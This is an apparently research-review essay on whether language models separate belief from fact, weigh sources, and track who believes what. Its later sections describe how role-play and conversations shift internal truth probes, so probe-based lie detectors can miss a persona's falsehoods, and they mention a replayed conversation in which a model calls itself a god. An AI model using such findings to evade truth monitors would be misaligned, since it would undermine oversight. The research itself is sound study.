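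Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives results for 24 models. Models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and later models were 34.3% less likely. For third-person beliefs, the drop was 15.5% in the older models and 1.6% in the later ones.

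The wording may make third-person questions easier. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, reports that models are more inclined to attribute a false belief to John when the text uses a phrase like "John thinks" than when it gives an indirect clue, such as where John looks for something. People show the same bias. A model that does well on "Mary believes that X" might do worse if it had to infer Mary's belief from her actions.

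A sycophantic model and a model that fails KaBLE by refusing to confirm a user's belief both treat "I believe that X" mainly as a claim about X. The sycophantic model gives the claim too much weight, while the other rejects it and overlooks that the user is reporting a belief.

### A habit of checking facts

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points better at confirming true beliefs than false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". But with "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better when the doubted statement was false.

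This reversal is expected if the model checks whether the statement is true instead of answering the question. It would then say yes when somebody doubts a false statement, because the doubt is justified, and no when they doubt a true one.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of their responses, 42.9% were mainly concerned with whether the statement was true. On false statements, only 25.1% of those responses reached the right answer, compared with 75.8% of the rest. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added instructions that either required or forbade it. The table shows how often the models were right about false statements:

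| Wording | No added instruction, % | Fact-checking required, % | Fact-checking forbidden, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Adding one instruction removed more than 60% of the errors for the ordinary belief verbs. This strongly supports the view that the models track what the user said but answer a different question by default. It doesn't explain all the errors, since the models still failed to confirm about a fifth of these false beliefs and 38% of the vague memories.

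The right answer to every question in this test is yes, so anything that made the models more agreeable would also raise the scores. Nguyen and Salim checked for this in a separate experiment by reducing how much attention the model paid to the statement while writing its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, confirmation of false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When asked whether the same statements were true, the model still rejected 80% of the false ones, down from 83%, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to say yes. The method had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models.

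These tests measure whether a model acknowledges a belief in a single exchange. Summarising someone's argument fairly is harder, and alignment training may alter what the model writes.

### Quoting a sentence without vouching for it

Anyone who reports another person's claim has to repeat it without asserting it. The philosopher G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," illustrates the difference. Both halves can be true, but a speaker can't sensibly assert them together, because asserting that it is raining implies believing it. A speaker can, however, sensibly read "It is raining" from a worksheet and then say that she doesn't believe it.

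Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Almost all the models ranked the sentences as people do, as less sensible than an ordinary sentence but more sensible than a contradiction. When the speaker was reading aloud, acceptance of the sentences rose by 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering and by 40 points in models that did not. The same setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. It had little effect on acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the speaker hadn't read the first half from the worksheet. So the models were responding to whether she had vouched for the sentence, not just to the classroom setting.

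A model could get these answers right by working out what the speaker believes, or by recalling what philosophers have written about such sentences. To distinguish the two, Zheng and colleagues used a theory in which a listener interprets a sentence by considering when a speaker would say it:

$$P(\text{situation}\mid\text{sentence})\propto P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{situation})$$

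Each model estimated what a speaker would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations might have prompted a given sentence. If the model used its own predictions of the speaker to interpret sentences, the two sets of estimates should match.

Language models' predictions of what someone would say often didn't match their interpretations of the same sentence. In one situation, a woman has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would say the skywalk is not safe, and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when they interpreted the quoted sentence, they accepted her situation as a likely explanation. Of the situations that a model had ruled out when predicting what a speaker would say, it accepted between 2% and 34% when interpreting the sentence, depending on the model family.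 With reasoning turned on, the range was 27% to 58%.

Moore's name also appeared in the written reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. That conclusion may be too strong, because a listener can reasonably allow for people who speak in unexpected ways, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, success on a textbook example is weak evidence that a model will distinguish quotation from assertion in an unfamiliar document.

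### Scoring an answer by its conflicts

An answer can cite a document for every claim and still misrepresent a disagreement by leaving out the documents that contradict its claims. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that detects this. A model splits the answer into separate factual claims, then compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it.

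The first version of the score is the share of claims in conflict. The second also takes account of how many documents are on each side:

$$\text{conflict ratio}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, $D_i^+$ is the set of documents that support claim $i$, and $D_i^-$ is the set that contradicts it. Lower scores are better. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a claim that mentions both sides can gain support from both.

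Suppose seven documents date the town's founding to 1820 and three date it to 1850. An answer that gives only 1820 makes one claim, with a ratio of 3/10, or 0.3. All ten documents support "The sources give either 1820 or 1850," so its ratio is zero. But "Seven documents give 1820. Three give 1850." contains two claims. If the labelling model labels each claim by its date alone, their ratios are 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.5. An answer that correctly attributes both dates would then score worse than one that ignores the minority.

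Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their results. They had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write short reports on 100 contested topics, using documents that disagreed. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered that share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules, which included attributing information to its source, did no better overall, and for Qwen the share rose from 52.0% to 55.8%. The high shares could mean that the models took sides or that they attributed claims one at a time, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

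The labelling itself seems reliable. In 93.5% of 2,293 examples from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether a claim was in conflict. The researchers inspected 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes or outdated answers in the datasets.

Pointing out conflicts can also improve a model's answers. The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They had four models answer using web pages, then answer again after seeing which of their claims conflicted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0%, and the other three gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. Just telling the models to consider the evidence carefully helped less.

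However, the score gives every document equal weight. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After seeing the conflicts, it changed its answer because several pages claimed that chewing was illegal too.

### When one side is fan fiction

A factual answer should sometimes favor one source over another. If an encyclopedia gives an agency's budget as $11 billion and a character in fan fiction says it is $9.5 billion, the answer should use the encyclopedia's figure. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models do this, using generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters. They wrote the documents in the style of sources such as Encyclopedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, 4chan and a fan fiction site, and labelled each with a web address. In every prompt, they told the model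 to disregard untrustworthy sources.

In the simplest task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed almost always. These are the error rates for fan fiction, on its own and alongside a Britannica-style article:

| Model | Fan fiction alone, % | Choosing between contradictory figures, % | Writing a summary, % |
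|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini almost always chose the encyclopedia over the story when the two conflicted, so they clearly distinguished the better source. But they still used the story when no better source was available.

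Ahdritz and Kleiman found that the models could also identify the more trustworthy sources when asked separately. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro classed fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source, but it then included in the summary a grant programme that existed only in the story. In a test with real news articles, the same model rated Reuters as more trustworthy than an unknown site, but still answered "I don't know" because the two disagreed.

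Losing track of who said what does not easily explain these failures, since the model had the address of each document and could judge it correctly. But the tendency to use whatever is in the prompt is harder to correct with instructions than the tendency to fact-check a user's beliefs. Nguyen and Salim's instruction removed most of the errors with ordinary belief verbs, whereas the models in the SMeL Test had already been told to ignore untrustworthy sources and often failed to do so.

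The error rates may also include some answers that a user would find acceptable. In the fan fiction task, the researchers counted any failure to abstain as an error, presumably including answers like "a story on a fan fiction site puts the budget at $9.5 billion". In the contradiction task, they marked an answer wrong if it gave both figures, even though an answer like "Britannica gives $11 billion and a fan fiction story gives $9.5 billion" reports both sources accurately. ConflictScore might also count both halves of that sentence against the answer.

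## How does a network represent who believes what?

When a model keeps two parties' claims apart, its activations have to record which claim belongs to whom. Researchers have mostly studied this with short stories in which a character has a false belief. Psychologists use such stories to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. These stories are useful here because a question about the facts and a question about what the character believes have different answers.

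### Noor's milk pitcher

An early study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used two open models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed each story. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they then trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it.

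In Mistral, the best head gave 97.8% accuracy for the facts and 78.3% for the character's belief, where chance is 50%. Many heads encoded the facts well, but most did no better than chance on the belief, and those that did were in the middle layers. A third type of probe chose among the four possible combinations of facts and belief, and its best accuracy was 79.0%. Chance is 25% for this task, but a probe could score nearly 50% using a head that encoded only the facts and guessing the belief.

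The probes can't have relied only on the words "does not see". Each version of the story came with one statement that the character believed and one that she didn't, so a probe that used only those words would be right 50% of the time, as would a probe that used only whether the statement was true. A probe has to combine the two, and a linear probe can't do that unless the model has already partly combined them. The model's own rule might still be shallow, such as "if the character misses the change, choose the value mentioned first".

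To check whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, then asked multiple-choice questions about what the character believed:

| Model and change to activations | Character saw the change, % correct | Character missed it, % correct | Both versions correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
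| Mistral, towards the character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from the facts | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, "character believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, "character believes it, but it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without intervention, Mistral usually answered questions about a mistaken character with the facts. Steering it towards the character's belief had no effect, perhaps because the signal for the facts was too strong. Steering it along the direction that separated the two perspectives doubled its accuracy on false beliefs. This also raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8% to 71.0% in a second set of stories written to a different template.

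DeepSeek's 27-point gain in accuracy on false beliefs overstates its improvement, because the push mostly made it favour the outdated answer, whether or not the character had seen the change. The share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed.

Even then, the tendency to answer with the facts instead of a character's false belief was a weakness of small models. GPT-4 answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly. But probes and steering don't explain how any model works out the answer from the story.

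### Tags and pointers

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of that process, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical test story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The researchers told the model to answer "unknown" if a character had no belief about a container.

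The explanation depends on how attention works. At position $t$ in the text, a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and at each earlier position $s$ it computes a key vector $k_s$. The weight it gives to position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to s}\propto\exp\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head therefore copies information mainly from positions whose keys match its query.

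Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model copies one tag to two places. The first copy, the address, sits next to information that may be needed later. The second copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need that information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the information to the pointer's position. This suits a model that processes text from left to right, because it processes the story before it has the question.

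Suppose the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. The model tags each item by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first state. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of each.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for the first character and first object alongside the tag for the first state. It does the same at "coffee" with the second set. Each drink now carries the tags of a complete triple.
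3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the tags for the second character and second object travel to the last token of the prompt. They match the address stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves the tag "second state".
4. That tag becomes a new pointer. It matches the word with the same tag, and the model retrieves "coffee" and prints it.

If the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the answer should be "unknown", because neither stored pair combines the first character with the second object.

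### Testing the algorithm by swapping activations

Prakash and colleagues used activation patching to check that the model relies on these tags. They ran the model on two prompts, copied some activations from the second run into the same place in the first, and let the first run continue. If the copied activations hold the hypothesized information, the answer should change in a predictable way. Each experiment used 80 pairs of prompts built from stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

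The most convincing test used a second prompt in which Carla and her cup came first and all the drinks were new. The right answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original prompt and tea, the first drink, in the new one. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the new prompt into the original.

Copying the last token's activations after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the token held the drink itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". That was the wrong answer to both prompts, but it is what the algorithm predicts if the copied activations meant "first state", because beer was the first drink in the original story.

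Other swaps located the earlier steps:

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer | Layers where the swap worked |
|---|---|---|
| Tags on the characters and objects, with the drinks' activations held fixed | The story's other drink | 20–34 |
| Addresses and state tags stored at the drinks | The story's other drink | 33–38 |
| State tag at the last token | The drink in the other position | 34–52 |
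| Answer at the last token | The drink from the other prompt | After 56 |

In the second swap, the researchers copied activations only between identical words. The word "beer" received activations from another "beer" in a different position, so the identity of the drink couldn't explain the change. They checked the first swap by also swapping the tags without holding the drinks' activations fixed. This should change the address and the pointer together, so that they still match and the answer stays the same, and the answer did stay the same.

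The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model.

### When one character can see the other

If the story also includes "Bob can observe Carla's actions," Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee. The model handles this with a third lookback. At the sentence about who can see whom, it creates a tag for the relation between the two characters. It keeps one copy of the tag there and sends another to the words that follow. When it reaches the question, it uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla, which it adds to what Bob knows.

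To test this, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character couldn't see the other's actions and patched in activations from a story in which he could. Between layers 10 and 23, patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. After layer 31, patching only the question and answer tokens worked. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. This fits a lookback, because changing only one of the two copies leaves a pointer that doesn't match its address.

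The researchers are less certain about what the model retrieves at this step. Their best guess is Carla's character tag. The patching worked less well when they blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, including the one about the observed character. But with only two characters, they couldn't identify the retrieved information.

With three characters, the larger models still answered correctly when nobody could see anybody else, but none consistently solved the version with visibility. Smaller models struggled even with two characters. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of questions correctly without visibility and 31% with it, compared with 95% and 92% for Llama-3-70B.

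In stories like Noor's, Llama-3-70B seemed to use pointers in similar layers, although Prakash and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary. The model encoded the tags in quite different parts of its activation space, so a probe that reads them in one kind of story might fail in another, even if the model follows the same steps in both.

In these experiments, Bob and Carla also never hold different beliefs about the same container, which is the kind of conflict that matters most here. In a prompt where the civil registry gives 1820 and a resident gives 1850, both claims concern the same thing, so only the tag for the speaker could select the right year. The algorithm ought to handle this case, but the stories didn't test it.

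### Beliefs, photographs and Python

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with two things that don't involve minds, to test whether a model has special machinery for minds. The first is a photograph of a food truck on Elm Avenue, which becomes outdated when the truck moves to Juniper Lane. The second is a few lines of Python in which a list is changed after being copied. The copy keeps the old value, while a second name for the original list gives the new one.

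Patching each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B separately showed how far each patch moved the answer. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or code variable no longer matched the current state of the world. Another group in later layers retrieved the answer. The first group's effects were correlated across the three tasks, at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

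Sahin and colleagues could also steer the heads with directions from other tasks. A direction estimated from photographs moved the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (units of log-odds between two answers), slightly more than the 20.9 for a direction estimated from beliefs. One from code moved them by 15.6. When the researchers shuffled the same directions among the heads, the effect was within one logit of zero. The belief direction transferred less well to the other tasks, with 68% of the photograph direction's effect on photographs and 36% of the code direction's effect on code.

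This makes it less likely that the model had memorised the plots of false-belief stories, since Python code has no plot. It also suggests a narrower reading of the heads, in which they signal "use the old value" or "use the current one". That is enough when there is only one outdated belief, but with two speakers the model must also know whose old value to use. Sahin and colleagues call this an important test for future work, and they accept that an abstract template could still explain their results. Results on more varied stories also give reason for caution. In earlier work they cite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to zero on stories chosen to be difficult.

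Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of contexts. They told small open models that a cup was one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past, or somebody's belief or reported speech. They looked for a small set of directions that controlled which colour the model would give. In three model families, directions trained on one type of context also controlled the answer in other types, far better than random directions did.

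On this account, the model stores each value in a slot and attaches a separate tag for the context in which it holds. It treats a belief like any other context. To rule out simpler explanations, Steele and colleagues reversed the order of the sentences, added filler text, and introduced a second object with its own two colours. The second object tests whether the model tracks which colour belongs to which object in which context, or only which colours appeared in the text.

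Steele and colleagues also discuss a more general objection, that if researchers can choose any mapping between an algorithm and a network's activations, however complicated, they can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. Steele and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing only linear mappings and comparing them with random ones. The objection applies less to the main swaps in Llama-3-70B, because those also worked when the researchers copied the whole activation vector without fitting a mapping.

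### Lawmakers and news outlets

Bob and Carla exist only in the prompt, but a model may have learned a great deal about a real speaker in training. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open models from 2023 to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians (members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president). The prompt gave the politician's name but no party or policy. They recorded the attention heads' outputs at the point where the statement would begin and trained linear probes on them to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which places lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) according to their votes.

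The rank correlation between predicted and real scores for politicians the probes hadn't seen was between 0.846 and 0.861, depending on the model. It was about 0.15 with randomly shuffled scores. The heads that predicted best were mainly in the middle layers.

Party probably accounts for most of the correlation. Suppose the two parties are the same size and their scores don't overlap. If the probe always puts lawmakers on the right side, the overall rank correlation is

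$$\rho=0.75+0.25\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation inside each party. A probe that knew every lawmaker's party and nothing else about them would score 0.75 if it ordered the members of each party at random. A score of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.4 within parties. On these assumptions, the models encode something about individual lawmakers beyond party, but much less reliably.

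The models could also have memorised the scores, which are public. Kim and colleagues checked this by applying the same probes, without further training, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' political slant. The outlets don't have DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes must have found something more general than memorised scores. What they found could be as simple as how often a name appears near words such as "conservative", which would still be information about the source.

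Steering the models by adding the probes' directions to their activations changed what the models wrote. The researchers generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues at different steering strengths and had GPT-4o rate each essay's slant. Its ratings on a sample closely matched those of a politically mixed group of people. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.61 for Llama-2-7B, 0.40 for Mistral-7B and 0.38 for Vicuna-7B. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and it also worked on two events that happened after Llama's training data ended.

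In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that single-axis concepts such as left–right can mix up different things, and they extend the analysis to several dimensions.

### A whole set of associations

Adopting a conservative's perspective may change only one number inside a model, or it may also change the relations among many concepts. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) tested this by telling eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The paper recorded the models' activations for 9,493 common words and constructed 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, such as good–bad and soft–hard.

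In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (correlation 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (correlation 0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (correlation 0.79).

That reversal is easy to predict because the prompt names a party, but other changes are harder to explain that way. Under the conservative persona, "hard" moved towards "good" and "strong", while under the liberal one, "collective" moved towards "successful". To test whether these changes matched how partisans write, Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate, older-style word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. They measured how the two sets of text differed in the relation between each pair of axes, then compared this with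 the difference between the two personas. Across the 528 pairs, the average correlation was 0.64.

The changed relations also predicted behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations along one axis while the model rated words on another, each persona's own geometry predicted the effects better than the opposite persona's. The correlations were 0.59 versus 0.44 for the liberal persona and 0.74 versus 0.57 for the conservative one. The personas also changed the output of probes trained to detect truth, so a probe's output may depend on who is supposed to be speaking.

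This looks much more like source tracking than pooling, since a one-line prompt recovers a pattern of associations specific to one side. But the sources here are groups of millions of people, and the experiment measures their associations rather than their claims.

### From speakers to claims in the weights

The stories and the political studies support different conclusions. In short prompts, patching gives strong evidence that some models keep a separate record of each character's beliefs and use those records to answer. The records depend on the prompt because tags such as "first character" apply to characters introduced there. A newspaper in the training data has no such tag until a prompt mentions it.

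For speakers known from training, the evidence is about a general position. A position can be enough to predict what somebody is likely to say, as the author type predicted the next proposition in Andreas's toy encyclopedia, but it can't replace a record of what they did say. If a senator broke with her party on one bill, her place on a left–right axis would wrongly predict her view of that bill. Kim and colleagues tested whether activations predicted voting scores, not whether the models could recover a politician's actual statements.

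For claims stored in the weights, the closest evidence is still the experiment with conflicting biographies, which named no sources.

Activation patching could test whether a model links conflicting claims to their sources. After training a model on source A's date of 1820 and source B's date of 1850, researchers could prompt it with "According to A, the town's founding year was" and patch in activations from the same prompt with B's name. If the model has linked each date to its source, its answer should change to 1850. A third source that appeared in training but never mentioned the town would provide a control. Patching in activations from the prompt with its name should not produce 1850 any more often than using that prompt directly.

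## Does the internal truth signal follow the speaker?

Patching experiments show that some models keep a separate record of what each character in a story believes. Researchers have also found a more general signal in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and some hope to build lie detectors on it. But a model can speak as a character as well as describe one. When it speaks as a flat-earther, the signal might still mark the flat-earther's claims as false, or it might start marking them as true. If it marks them as true, a lie detector built on the signal would miss any falsehood the character believes.

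### How to find a truth direction

Researchers start with simple statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and the same sentence with Germany. They run each statement through the model, record the activations $h$ at one token, and fit a linear probe:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ point along the truth direction, and $b$ is a constant. The further an activation lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe labels the statement true. Researchers can then freeze the probe and apply it to the same statement in a new context, so any change in its output must come from a change in the activations.

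A direction that separates true from false statements in one setting may fail in another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning problems, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some directions that work across many subjects and others that work in only one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, showed that preceding sentences affect probes' outputs, including some sentences that should have no bearing on whether a statement is true.

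### Truth without labels

Pre-training doesn't label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would develop a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the direction forms because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the mentions concerned events that certainly did not happen. Two mentions from the same article were both of this kind about twice as often as expected by chance. However, an accurate article can also mention such events, for example by reporting that a minister did not resign, so such mentions are only a rough proxy for false claims.

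The researchers then trained small models on sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct. Otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading will predict the last attribute better. If there are many possible attributes, it saves

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

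bits per sequence. The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. This is the incentive from Andreas's toy encyclopedia again, with reliable and unreliable authors instead of A and B.

In the simplest version, which has one layer, the model compares what it reads with what it remembers. After subject $x$ and attribute $y$, its activations contain

$$\left(\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y\right)+\left(\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\alpha_1e_x\right)$$

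Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. The vectors $u$ stand for attributes and $e$ for subjects, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers. The first bracket is the remembered attribute minus the one in the text, and the second is the same comparison for subjects. The terms in each bracket largely cancel if the pair is true, but all remain if it is false.

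The network then normalises its activations, rescaling them to a fixed length. The comparison leaves less behind after a true pair, so rescaling magnifies the model's prediction for the second subject and makes it more confident. After a false pair, the prediction is flatter. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, a linear boundary between true and false pairs exists with normalisation but not without it.

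In a version with all parts trainable and 99% of sequences true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

Large models share some of this behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Moving its activations along the truth direction raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues consider their mechanism one possible way for a truth direction to arise, and don't expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism.

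"True" in this toy world means whatever the training data most often pairs with a subject, so the standard of truth comes from pooling sources. The signal describes the passage as well as the claim, because it affects how much the model relies on its memory for the next prediction. But the false attributes are random, so an unreliable author has no views of their own, unlike a flat-earther. A model that recognises a flat-earther can predict specific falsehoods, but the toy model doesn't show whether it would encode them as true.

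### Opposite day and the chakras

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked the signal through conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. They gave the model each yes/no question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations at that word. The probe had to separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of which answer the model would have chosen.

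In a first test, the researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's output flipped too. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore refitted it on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that separates true from false answers in both.

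They measured how well the new probe separated the answers with a margin score:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. A question whose right answer scores 2 and whose wrong answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, the same question subtracts 2. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores wrong answers higher than right ones.

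The researchers replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had written the assistant's half. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. For example, before the consciousness conversation, the probe scored the model's denial of subjective experiences as more factual than its claim to have them, and afterwards the order reversed. A new conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect.

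Gemma's answers changed along with the probe's output. The table shows how many it got right:

| Questions | No conversation, % | After consciousness conversation, % | After chakras conversation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The clearest evidence that the signal follows the speaker comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Gemma's margin swung back and forth as it alternated between the two roles. Gradual persuasion can't easily explain this, because earlier arguments for both sides stayed in the context.

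Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user asked the model to review its answers and the model criticised them. This moved the margin back towards the right answers, though not above zero. The researchers conclude that the model was playing a role and had not fundamentally changed its knowledge.

Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved when Gemma's context included a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more with a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. The signal therefore depends on more than the claims in the context, and whether the model itself appears to be making them seems to matter.

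The evidence comes from a small number of conversations. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too unreliably for the researchers to test it on the longer conversations. The researchers read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they couldn't show that the model uses this signal to choose its answers.

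### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different result with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They used 15 historical personas, including ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements the persona would have accepted and 120 the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

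The researchers induced each persona by describing it in the system prompt, putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, or finetuning the model on 300 replies in character. They also tried a more thorough method called character training, which trains the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then finetunes it on text in which the character describes itself.

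For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more broadly.

They read the activations at the end of each statement, which they placed in the user's turn. To compare models, they put the probe's score $s$ on a common scale:

$$\text{calibrated score}=\frac{s-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

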